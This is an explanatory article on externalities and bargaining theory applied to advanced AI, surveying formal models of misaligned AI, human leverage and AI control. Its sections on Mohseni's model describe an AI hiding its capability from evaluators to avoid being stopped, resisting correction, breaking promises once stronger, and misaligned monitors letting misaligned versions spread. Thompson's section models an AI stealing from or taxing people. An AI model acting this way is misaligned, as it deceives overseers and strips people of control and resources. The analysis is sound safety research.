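# How advanced AI systems might impose costs on parties who lack bargaining power

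## External costs, bargaining power and the parties at risk

An external cost, or negative externality, is a cost that falls on someone who did not agree to the activity that causes it and is not compensated for it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. People who suffer such costs can sometimes stop them or win compensation by suing, voting, striking, or paying the polluter to stop. People who can do none of these usually continue to bear the cost.

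Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may create external costs and change who can resist them. One worry is that the people who own or control AI systems will use them to push costs onto others. Another is that AI systems will come to pursue their own goals and push costs onto people in general. Both worries rest on ideas that economists first developed to analyze smoke, straying cattle and radio interference.

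### How bargaining can remove an external cost

The English economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of external costs in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Person A, while providing a paid service to person B, also does "disservices" to other people, who cannot make A compensate them. Pigou's examples include factory smoke that spoils buildings and forces households to spend more on washing and lamps, and a landowner whose game-keeping lets rabbits overrun the farm next door. A considers only A's own costs and receipts, and so does too much of the activity. Changing the contract between A and B will not help, because the injured party is not a party to it. Pigou's remedy was a tax. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that a tax equal to the harm leads the polluter to produce as much as it would if it bore the whole cost itself.

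In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that protecting the neighbours from harm imposes a loss on the factory, and that the sensible aim is to avoid the larger loss. He then argued that people who can bargain freely will do this without a tax.

Suppose a factory gains 100 a year from a process whose smoke costs its neighbours 150. If the neighbours have a right to clean air and can sue, the factory would have to pay them at least 150 to continue, which is more than it gains, so it stops. If the factory has the right to pollute, it also stops, because the neighbours can offer it between 100 and 150 to do so. A payment of 120 would leave the factory 20 better off than polluting and the neighbours 30 better off than putting up with the smoke.

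Coase used the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's field. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is legally liable, he pays the farmer $3 for that damage. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he forgoes that money by keeping it. Either way, the third steer costs him $3, so he keeps it only if it earns him more than that. The law therefore affects who pays whom, and who ends up richer, but not how many cattle graze.

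Economists came to call this result the Coase theorem, but they have never agreed on its exact content. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of published versions, many of them inconsistent with one another, and offered one that he considers logically valid. In that version, rational parties who can transact at no cost will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. The outcome will be the same whoever holds the rights only if two further conditions are met. One is technical, and the other is that nobody's lack of wealth prevents them from registering how much a thing is worth to them. Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", and Medema estimates that he gave about two-thirds of the article to a different approach that takes the costs of coordination seriously.

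### When the injured party cannot bargain

Suppose the factory's neighbours have only 20 to spend. If they hold the right to clean air and can afford to enforce it, the activity still stops. If the factory holds the right, the activity continues because the most they can offer is 20, which is less than the factory's gain of 100. The activity brings in 100 and costs 150, a net loss of 50 every year.

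An economist who measures harm by what the victims would pay to avoid it will miss that loss. The neighbours can offer only 20, so the harm is counted as 20 and the activity looks efficient. Boyce (1994), in *Inequality as a Cause of Environmental Degradation*, made the same point about air pollution: the "efficient" amount of dirty air is higher where the people who breathe it are poor. Arriving at 150 requires a different measure, such as the sum the neighbours would demand to give up a right to clean air. Which figure should count depends on who should hold the right, and bargaining theory doesn't settle that.

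Coase's argument assumes that the parties have money to bargain with, but it also assumes other things that many parties lack. Some have no right that a court will recognise, and Coase held that rights cannot be traded until the law has assigned them. Animals cannot make an offer or bring a suit. Other parties do not know that anyone is harming them. Bargaining is also harder when many people are involved, because they have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Coase accepted that where smoke affects a great many people, government regulation may well do better. Helbling reaches a similar conclusion about greenhouse gases, because everyone benefits from the atmosphere and nobody owns it. People who are not yet born face nearly all of these obstacles.

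Boyce concentrated on losers who exist, know what is happening to them and still cannot prevent it. He imagined an office shared by someone who enjoys cigars and someone who hates smoke. How much smoking goes on will probably depend on which of them is the boss and which the secretary. In his account, societies settle such conflicts by weighing gains and losses according to the power of the people who feel them. If an activity expands until one more unit harms the losers four times as much as it benefits the winners, Boyce infers that the winners have four times the power. He conceded that this is circular, because it infers power from the outcomes that power is supposed to explain. But he argued that it still predicts that the same people will keep losing, and that they will be weak by other measures. He pointed to a 1987 finding that hazardous-waste sites in the United States stood disproportionately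 where racial minorities lived. The finding fits his prediction, but a similar pattern could arise if firms put dumps where land is cheap and poorer people move there afterwards. A later encyclopedia entry, *The environmental consequences of inequality* (Boyce, 2023), again traced the ability to impose costs to relative economic and political power.

Power matters for Pigou's tax as well, because a government has to levy it, and the firms that would pay may have more influence over that government than the people the tax would protect.

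Pigou deliberately excluded one kind of loss that is important for AI. When a better machine lowers the price of a product, the owners of older machines lose money. Pigou denied that this is a social cost, because buyers gain from the lower price what the old producers lose. A worker whose wage falls because software does the same job more cheaply is in a similar position, since the employer or the customer gains what the worker loses. The worker did not agree to this loss and is not compensated for it, so it is an external cost in the broad sense given at the start, though economists usually classify it separately as a pecuniary externality. Pigou's reasoning shows that society as a whole need not lose, but it does not show that the loser shares in the gain. The owner of a canal ruined by the railway could at least travel cheaply by train, but lower prices do not help a person who has no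 income at all.

### Leverage and the disagreement point

When the parties do bargain, the terms depend on what happens if they fail to agree. A party's disagreement point is what it would have left in that case, and its leverage is what it could withhold or the harm it could do. Bargaining power is the broader ability to get good terms, which depends on leverage, skill, patience and information.

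In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash considered the simplest case, in which two rational people have equal bargaining skill and fully know each other's preferences. His solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points, which are what each would get without an agreement. If they are dividing money and each values every extra unit the same, however much they already have, each receives its disagreement point plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

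Suppose A and B divide 100. Without an agreement, A would have 60 and B would have 10, so an agreement adds 30. The table shows the result, and how it changes if A negotiates better and takes nine-tenths of the gain, or if A can eliminate B's fallback without losing anything itself.

| Situation | A's fallback | B's fallback | Added by agreement | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
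| Equal skill | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| A takes nine-tenths of the gain | 60 | 10 | 30 | 87 | 13 |
| Equal skill, and A can ruin B | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

Skill alone can push B down towards 10 but never below it. To get B to accept less, A has to make failed talks worse for B. A can gain from a threat without carrying it out. In the last row, A is 5 better off than in the first only because it could do the damage. Nash extended his theory to bargaining that involves threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

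Coase noticed a similar possibility, that the rancher in his example might enlarge the herd before bargaining began so that the farmer would pay more to have it reduced. He set this aside because it would not change the final number of cattle. That is a fair reply if the question is herd size, but the manoeuvre matters a good deal for the farmer's income. The farmer can fence the cattle out for $9 a year, so he will never pay the rancher more than that. A farmer who could not build a fence would have no such limit, short of giving up the land.

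Suppose, finally, that B had 30 before A arrived, but A then took over land or customers that B used to live on, reducing B's fallback to 10. B will now accept a deal worth 25. Both sides agree willingly and nothing is wasted, yet B is 5 worse off than if A had never come. That loss is still an external cost, because B agreed to the deal but not to the arrival that made it attractive. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes the same comparison for humanity, replacing B's 30 with the pre-AI baseline (how well off people were before advanced AI).

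### AI as an instrument and AI as an agent

In the first version of the worry, A stands for the people who own or control AI, and B for everyone else. The AI does what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants. The economist Daron Acemoglu took this view in *Harms of AI* (2021). He argued that the costs he described come from developing AI "to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens", and are not inherent in the technology. He doubted that more competition between firms would be enough to contain them, and favoured regulation and policies to redirect research. He also said there was no conclusive evidence at the time that the costs were imminent or substantial.

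In the second version, A is the AI agent itself, a system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, negotiating or running software, with little supervision. Saying that it has goals does not imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Mohseni assumes only that the system reliably acts as though it were pursuing some outcome, and that this outcome can differ from the one its developers intended. If it does, the AI's owners could be among those who lose.

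Alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals give weight to what people want, means different things depending on whether the system is a tool or an agent. A tool perfectly aligned with its owner offers no protection to anyone the owner is content to ignore. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, what matters is how much its controllers care about everyone else, rather than how much the machine cares about people. The remedies also differ. Courts can seize owners' assets, and in most countries fellow citizens can outvote them. The same laws restrain an AI agent only while someone can enforce them against it.

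Some cases fall in between. An agent carrying out a lawful instruction may harm an outsider in a way that its principal neither asked for nor knew about. The outsider then bears an ordinary external cost of the kind Pigou described, but must also work out whom to hold responsible.

### Who might lose and who might gain

Boyce began by asking who wins from any harmful activity, who loses, and why the winners can impose the cost on the losers. The parties who might lose from AI differ most in what they could do about it.

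| Possible losers | How the cost might reach them | What they can withhold or do |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Lower pay or lost jobs where AI does the work more cheaply | Withhold labour, while employers need it; vote |
| Residents near data centres, the buildings that house AI computers | Noise, and competition for electricity and water | Object to planning permission, sue, vote |
| Poor countries | Loss of export work to AI that foreign companies own | Withhold minerals or access to their markets, if they have much of either |
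| Clients with weaker AI agents | Worse terms in deals that the agents negotiate | Walk away, if another seller exists |
| Animals | More intensive farming, loss of habitat | Nothing, unless people act for them |
| Future people | Damage or institutions that later generations cannot undo | Nothing, unless people act for them |
| Humanity as a whole | An AI that takes over land, energy and materials | Withhold what the AI still needs; impose costs on it |

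The companies that build and run AI are most likely to gain, along with their shareholders and the owners of inputs that are hard to get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. Employers would save on wages, governments could administer and police with fewer people, and clients with stronger agents would get better terms. In the second version of the worry, the AI itself gains, but only in the sense that it achieves more of its goal.

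Many people both gain and lose. A worker may lose a salary but still buy cheaper goods or own shares through a pension fund, and future people might inherit new medicines along with the damage. A loser, in Boyce's sense, is someone whose losses exceed their gains.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has yet observed an AI that needs nothing from people, so most of the evidence on the larger question is indirect. A formal model shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions may already contain most of the conclusion. Mohseni, for example, assumes that AI will depend less on people as it grows more capable, and acknowledges that the model does not prove this. Economic and political arguments can identify how people might lose leverage, but they seldom establish how much or how soon.

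History and the treatment of animals include cases in which strong parties imposed enormous costs on weak ones and cases in which they held back. These cases are evidence about humans and their institutions, and an AI might not have similar motives or meet similar restraints. Experiments with bargaining agents are more directly relevant, because a researcher can give one side a stronger model and hold everything else fixed. However, the stakes are usually artificial, and the results may not carry over to newer models.

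A well-documented incident proves that a kind of harm can occur outside the laboratory, but it gives little idea of how often, since few people publish reports when nothing goes wrong. The costs that residents and workers bear today are the strongest evidence, at least where researchers can separate the effect of AI from other causes. However, companies still need workers, customers and planning permission, so today's costs are a poor guide to what would happen if that need disappeared.

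## Formal models in which a stronger AI leaves people worse off

An AI can harm people without being hostile to them. If its objective omits something they value, and that thing uses resources the AI could use to pursue the objective, the AI will tend to destroy it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this must happen.

### When an objective leaves something out

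In one model, a person values several features of the world and would like more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person cannot list everything they value, so they give the AI an objective that includes only some of it. The AI then keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, good engagement, diverse content and the well-being of the community. Each of these gets a score, and overall value is the sum of the four scores. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squared scores at 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The table shows how such a site changes from an illustrative starting point.

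| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The AI makes the designers better off at first. But its own score keeps rising past the point that is best for them, so it continues and leaves them worse off than when it started.

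The loss in this example stops at 14.1, but in the general theorem overall value eventually falls below any given level, whichever features the objective includes. The theorem requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or worse for the person, and that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough before it reaches a floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the objective never changes and that the AI never stops short of the best score it can reach.

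The model also assumes that increasing any feature people value always uses up some of a shared budget, so a feature left out of the AI's objective never helps the AI achieve that objective. Under this assumption, a factory that ignored its workers' health would lose nothing by ruining it, whereas real factories produce less when their workers are ill.

Relaxing the assumptions can remove the harm. If the AI has to hold the omitted features constant, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain for the person. Regularly revising the objective can also guarantee improvement, provided that the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not obstruct the revisions. But in the model, the person who revises the objective is also the one harmed by what it omits. A company may have little reason to revise its AI's objective when the harm falls on a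 stranger, such as someone whose water supply the AI damages.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend this result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They report an objection by Neth that a designer might simplify people's values without omitting any, and show that such an objective can also be catastrophic under certain conditions. In another example, an AI controls two railway switches and rates three of the four possible settings exactly as people do. The fourth setting causes a crash, which people value at 0 and the AI at 1, so a sufficiently powerful AI chooses the crash. This proves that a disastrous objective can look nearly right, but does not establish how often training would produce one.

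Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that disaster usually results when a very capable agent pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want to prevent it. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, though the paper also considers a version in which similar outcomes share a value. It adds that most recorded cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that an agent with suitably limited capability can do some good even with a flawed objective.

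*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats severe failure as a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more cautiously that whether a flawed measure becomes harmful depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting. The theorems support the more cautious view, because each one holds only under specific conditions.

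### The parts of Mohseni's model

People in these models set objectives, but they do not bargain. Mohseni considers an AI that has its own goal and may need something from people. He asks when the two sides can form a mutualism, the biological term for a relationship that leaves each better off than it would be without the other. His paper is a recent preprint, and no other researcher appears to have published a response to it. He says that he used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to help with the mathematics and drafting, and that he reviewed the proofs himself.

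The two sides divide one unit of resources. The table lists the relevant quantities and their values in the worked example below. The formulas are Mohseni's, but the values are illustrative.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human share (x) | The part of all resources that people receive | Depends on the bargain |
| Human productivity (s) | How much people get out of resources, compared with 1 before AI | 5 |
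| Working threshold | The share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going | 0.1 |
| Capability (κ) | How much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources | 10 or 100 |
| AI independence (θ) | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people's help | Varies |
| Alignment (α) | The weight the AI gives to people's payoff, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| Human cost of failure (δ) | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |
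| AI cost of failure (γ) | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full potential output | 0, unless stated |

People's payoff from a share x of the world's resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is their productivity. The payoff rises with the share, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their baseline payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. With a productivity of 5, they get the same payoff from a share of 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 is 1. They could therefore give up four-fifths of the resources and be no worse off than before AI.

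The AI's output is κ(1 − x) if people receive at least the working threshold, and a fraction θ of that if they receive less. Its payoff is (1 − α) times its output plus α times people's payoff, where α is its alignment. An AI with α = 0 gives people resources only in return for what they supply, while the only goal of an AI with α = 1 is people's payoff.

If bargaining fails, people are left with half of 0.632, or 0.316. They might lose the other half in a fight, or because the AI takes land, energy and materials they relied on. The 0.316 is their disagreement point, and they would accept any deal that gives them more.

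Mohseni also includes a measure of negotiating strength, which covers advantages such as patience and speed that do not depend on what either side would get without a deal. When the AI has full strength, it gets the best deal for itself that people will still accept.

### What people can get from an AI that gives them no weight

Suppose the AI's alignment is 0. If people hold a share x of the resources and help the AI, it produces κ(1 − x). If it has all the resources but no help, it produces κθ, where θ is its independence. The AI therefore gains from working with people only if x is below 1 − θ. People are better off than before AI only if x is above 0.2. Both conditions can hold only if θ is below 0.8.

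Capability does not appear in this condition because it multiplies the AI's output by the same factor whether or not the AI works with people. An AI that became a hundred times more capable but depended on people just as much would be willing to give them the same share of its output.

The two sides may not reach a deal that suits them both, even if one exists. The next table gives the human payoff when the two sides have equal negotiating strength and when the AI has full strength.

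| AI independence | Upper limit on the share the AI would give | Human payoff, equal strength | Human payoff, AI at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | No deal | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When the AI's independence is 0.7, it would still gain from a deal that restored people's old payoff, but equal bargaining leaves them with 0.58. An AI with full bargaining strength gives people only the working threshold of 0.1, which is worth 0.393 to them, and it would give no more even if it depended on them completely.

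That last result holds only if people need more resources to recover their old payoff than to keep working. If AI raised human productivity to 20, the same share of 0.1 would be worth 0.86, well above the baseline, and people would gain even from the hardest bargain. Productivity gains could therefore protect people as long as the AI needed them.

Competition between AI systems would also help. Mohseni finds that if several of them bid for people's cooperation, they push the human share up to the full value of that cooperation, which is 1 − θ. At an independence (θ) of 0.7, people would receive 0.3 of the resources, worth 0.78. At 0.9 they would receive only 0.1, worth 0.39, however many bidders there were. Mohseni makes a similar point about comparative advantage, the principle that people can find useful work even if machines do everything better. The principle implies that people add something,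 but in this model they must add more than a fifth of the AI's output.

In one of Mohseni's illustrations, capability, independence, negotiating strength and the harm to people from failure all rise together. Productivity is 3, so people need a third of the resources to match the baseline, and a deal that gives them at least that much remains possible until independence reaches about 0.67. But the deal the parties actually reach falls below the baseline once independence reaches about 0.34.

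People's second source of leverage is the damage they can do if bargaining fails. If the AI is fully independent, a deal that keeps people above the baseline is possible only if they could destroy more than 0.2 of its potential output. If they can destroy 3 units, that is 0.3 of the potential output of an AI with a capability of 10, but only 0.03 at a capability of 100. The threat therefore stops being enough unless people's ability to do damage grows with the AI's capability. Such a deal would also not be a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people were not there.

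### How much alignment would make up for lost leverage

Now suppose the AI is fully independent and people cannot damage it. Giving people a share of 0.2 costs it 0.2κ of output and provides them with a payoff of 0.632. The AI will make that trade only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × 0.2κ. Rearranging gives a lower bound on alignment:

α > 0.2κ / (0.2κ + 0.632)

The bound is about 0.76 at a capability of 10 and 0.97 at a capability of 100. It holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has full negotiating strength, the required alignment rises to about 0.84 and 0.98 at those capabilities.

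These numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, as Mohseni acknowledges, so an alignment of 0.9 can't be interpreted without knowing those units. He claims that for any fixed choice of units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

That claim depends on a premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals. As the AI grows more capable, the value of extra resources to it must rise without limit relative to their value to people. An AI that only had to keep one power station running would not meet this condition. Mohseni cites the familiar argument that almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, but says it is a further assumption that their relative value to the AI rises with its capability.

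The premise that the value of goals grows with capability makes a large difference. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, both with and without this premise. An alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 was required in 42% of the combinations with the premise and in none without it. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

Economic growth is another reason to doubt that near-perfect alignment is necessary. If human productivity rose from 5 to 50 while the AI's capability rose from 10 to 100, the required alignment at full negotiating strength would stay at 0.84. Mohseni accepts this but replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce how much they need only up to a point, whereas pursuing an open-ended goal can use any quantity of resources. He does not estimate where that point lies.

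Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that does not need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people who care only about consumption could be satisfied with few resources. But people may also value being able to correct the AI, and an AI with any goal of its own has a reason to resist correction. In his extension of the model, the more effective human oversight is, the more aligned the AI must be to accept it. If people weigh control and consumption equally and the AI has fully achieved its goal, the minimum alignment is 0.33 when full control leads to a correction a quarter of the time, and 0.67 when it always does. The result holds even if the AI's goal can be fully satisfied, but it assumes that no increase in consumption could compensate people for losing all control.

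An AI trained on an imperfect measure of people's welfare may also be less aligned than it appears. Suppose its alignment is nominally 0.98, but half of the measure it follows is constant regardless of people's actual payoff. In Mohseni's formula its effective alignment is 0.96, which is below the 0.97 minimum at a capability of 100. This flaw only weakens the AI's concern for people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a more dangerous error, which gives the AI a reason to reduce whatever the measure omits.

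### Promises that a stronger AI might not keep

People may foresee losing leverage and try to prevent it. Mohseni models this with two periods. After the first, people can preserve the current deal by stopping the transition to a more capable and independent AI. If they let the transition continue, both sides bargain again from their new positions.

If the current deal gives people 0.8 and they expect only 0.4 from the next one, they will stop the transition. Yet the stronger AI might have produced enough to give people 0.9 and still do better itself, so stopping can make both sides worse off. A promise of 0.9 would solve this if people could rely on it, but the AI would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Political scientists have used the same reasoning to explain why a declining state may start a war that both sides would prefer to avoid.

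A moderate amount of alignment can make this worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, people wastefully stop the transition in 65% of the possible later situations when the AI's alignment is 0, and in 86% when it is 0.8. The more aligned AI offers a generous first deal, so people have more to protect. The percentage of situations in which they wastefully stop falls to 43% at an alignment of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 and above.

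Binding the AI to terms in advance would help, but whatever enforces them must still work against a system that may outthink it. The terms also depend on how much leverage each side has at the time of the agreement. Mohseni concludes that people should set up such commitments while they can still stop the transition.

People would also need to know when to stop a stronger AI. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. If being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, hiding its capability lowers its payoff by 3, and evaluators detect the deception 40% of the time, the AI can expect 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 from hiding, compared with nothing from being honest. An aligned AI that values continuing has the same incentive, so catching an AI hiding its capability does not show whether it is misaligned. The result assumes that highly capable systems are rare enough for people to keep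 trusting low scores on capability evaluations. Mohseni recommends not basing decisions to stop an AI on capability alone.

### Which AI systems spread

The models so far include only one AI. In practice, developers copy, modify and retire many versions, and aligned versions are at a disadvantage if versions spread according to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned versions give people 20% of the resources they hold, and misaligned versions give nothing. If a misaligned version loses half its resources when caught, monitors have to catch more than 40% of misaligned versions to stop them from spreading faster than aligned ones.

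The problem changes if the monitors are AI systems from the population they watch. Suppose that monitors would catch 80% of misaligned versions if every monitor were aligned, but that misaligned monitors catch none. Misaligned versions then die out if they start as less than half of the population, and take over if they start as more than half. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside that population.

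One well-aligned AI might not be enough to protect people either. If several AI systems care somewhat about people, each would prefer that another provide for them. In Mohseni's model, a system that gives less keeps more and grows faster. If even one system with resources is less aligned than required, the human share eventually drops to 0.2 or lower.

These results assume that resources determine which versions spread. At present, developers choose which models to release, and customers can abandon a model that harms them. Mohseni counts both as penalties, and notes that selection by developers is more like breeding domestic animals than natural selection. The condition may be easy to meet for now. It would become harder to meet if people became less able to detect misalignment as AI grew more capable, or if AI systems gained more control over their own copying. Selection by customers also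 does little to protect outsiders, since a customer may be content with a model that harms someone else.

### Which people keep leverage

A group has leverage over the AI only if it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, or if it acts together with the other suppliers. If two identical groups can each supply something the AI needs, the AI can buy from whichever asks for less, so they undercut each other until the winner is no better off than it would be with no deal. This is true however badly the AI needs the input.

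Control over advanced chips might meet that description, but the leverage would belong to whoever controls them. In a numerical example, Mohseni gives 5% of the population control over what the AI depends on. This elite stays above the baseline even if the AI has zero alignment, as long as its independence is below 0.92. Everyone else already needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above the baseline when independence is 0.5.

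That gap depends on more than ownership. Mohseni also assumed that the rest of the population had less negotiating strength and would lose 80% of its old payoff if bargaining failed, compared with 20% for the elite. When he gave both groups the same negotiating strength and the same loss from failed bargaining, the rest of the population needed no alignment at that level of independence. The example shows how a majority could lose while an elite gains, but much of the inequality comes from its assumptions.

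### Does AI have to become independent, or take what people have?

Mohseni assumes that AI grows more independent of people, which would happen if AI could do all the work that people do and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. But if new tasks for people keep appearing, as the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have suggested they might, AI's dependence on people need not end. Even independence of 0.9 might be harmless if productivity had risen so far that people needed less than a tenth of the resources to keep working and to match their old payoff. At full independence that protection disappears, because every unit of resources that an AI with no alignment leaves to people sets back its own goal.

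But an AI that does not need people could also leave them alone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models such an AI choosing whether to trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. That claim is about agents that all have power, whereas Mohseni is concerned with what happens after one side has lost it.

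In his own reply, Mohseni says people end up worse off only if they lose something when bargaining fails. Otherwise they keep their baseline of 0.632, even though the mutualism has ended. He argues that such a loss doesn't require violence, because an AI that outbids people for land and energy also reduces what they have left. He expects it to want those resources if its goals are insatiable, so that premise matters here as well.

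The model explains why people could be pushed down to their disagreement point, but the level of that point, and so the size of their loss, is also an assumption. If people would lose half of their old payoff when talks fail, a fully independent AI with an alignment of 0 can leave them with 0.316. If they would lose only a twentieth, they keep at least 0.60.

### Could institutions take the place of alignment?

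Laws might protect people even from an AI that neither needs nor values them. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes a mutualism between humans and AI that requires governance. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property and make contracts, so that the systems would have more to gain from trade than from conflict.

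Mohseni replies that an AI has less incentive to trade with people as it needs them less. Institutions could still deter mistreatment by penalizing it. With an independence of 0.9, for example, people's help accounts for 0.1 of the AI's output, so a penalty worth more than another 0.1 would make a deal above the baseline possible. The same legal penalty would matter less to a more capable AI, so penalties would have to grow with the AI's capability.

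If laws still hold after people have lost all leverage, something must be enforcing them. Mohseni thinks this would have to be either another AI, whose own alignment then matters, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which he regards as a form of alignment. Counting such a constraint as alignment partly broadens the term. A built-in rule against taking people's property could protect them without making the AI value their welfare, and designing that rule may be a different task from giving an AI the right goals.

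If AI remains a tool, the people who control it are the stronger party in the model. Whether they would need anything from other people depends on how much of the economy, the state and the army they could run with AI, which the model does not determine.

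## Formal arguments that a stronger AI would hold back

A strong party may leave a weak one with something because it profits from doing so. Economists have used this idea to explain why some rulers tax their subjects instead of robbing them. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applied it to AI in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (November 2025, revised June 2026). He grants most of the pessimists' assumptions. His AI is a superintelligence, far more capable than any person, and it gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which people own.

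### Punishing, leaving and refusing to produce

Thompson begins with a world in which people can punish theft, for example by fining the AI or limiting its electricity. An AI that wants zinc would gain most from stealing it unpunished, less from buying it, and least from stealing it and being punished. It therefore buys the zinc, as long as it expects people to carry out the punishment. People will punish the AI only if they lose less by doing so than they would from the theft. If they would lose 10 units from a theft and 6 from punishing it, the threat is credible. If they would lose 12 from punishing it, the AI steals and people put up with it, much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive. The model treats humanity as a single player, so it leaves out the possibility that a theft could ruin one town but do too little harm to everyone else for them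 to punish it.

Next, the AI becomes too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival that would take less, so the local AI limits what it takes in order to keep them. It still never pays them for what they produce, because taking a share is cheaper than buying it. Competition helps people less here than in Mohseni's model, where AI systems bid for human cooperation. Owners of land and minerals would get little protection from a rival elsewhere, because they cannot move their land or mines.

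If the AI systems collude, or one of them dominates, people cannot turn to a rival. But the dominant AI can expect to collect from them for a long time. If it takes everything, they have no reason to produce much in future, so it may prefer to take a regular share and leave them enough to keep working. Thompson calls this taxation, though people get nothing in return. The reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain how autocrats behave.

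In the last case, an AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because other AI systems may seize the same goods later. People respond by producing only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal goods that nobody has made, so if it wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapted this argument from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Suppose buying zinc is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6. The zinc arrives after the payment, so the AI will pay only if it values a later gain at three-quarters or more of an immediate one. Refusing to produce does not protect things that already exist, such as land, ore and power stations, which an AI could take at once.

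| Situation | What people keep | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Their zinc, or its market price | Nothing, unless punishing costs more than the theft |
| They can move to a rival AI | Enough to make them stay | An unpaid share of their output every period |
| One AI controls them and wants their future output | Enough to keep them producing | The rest of their output, with no way to leave |
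| They face a one-time taker but can refuse to produce | Full payment in advance, if the AI is patient | Everything above subsistence, if it is not |

Thompson's payoffs do not quite match his claim that people do worse at each step. A patient AI that buys on credit gives people the full value of a trade, while one that taxes them gives them nothing in return.

### How patient the AI would have to be

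Suppose people produce 10 units in a period when they expect to keep some of them. An AI that takes all 10 gets only 2 in each later period, because people stop making an effort, whereas one that taxes them gets 6 every period and leaves them 4.

Which of these the AI prefers depends on its discount factor, δ, the value it places today on one unit that it will receive next period. A unit two periods away is worth δ², and so on. Taxing forever is therefore worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² and so on, which adds up to 6/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

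6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 6 ≥ 10 − 8δ, so taxing is worth at least as much as taking everything when the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 28. At 0.4, taxing is worth 10 and taking everything is worth 11.3.

In general, if taking everything yields S now and s in each later period, and taxing yields T, the condition is

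δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

The same formula applies when people can move to a rival. In that case, s is what the local AI collects after they leave.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against designing AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers have suggested as a way to make it less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. A patient AI might commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more. But an AI that could last indefinitely may still be impatient if it expects its developers to replace it next year, because it has little reason to protect income it will never collect.

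The result also depends heavily on the 2 units that the AI gets in each period after taking everything. If it could run the mines itself, it might get 5, and it would hold back only if its discount factor were at least 0.8. If it could get 6 or more, it would take everything however patient it was. Thompson rules this out by assuming that taxing always yields more per period than the AI would get after a theft. A patient AI would also be more willing to invest in machines that could replace the miners, because it gives more weight to what they would produce later.

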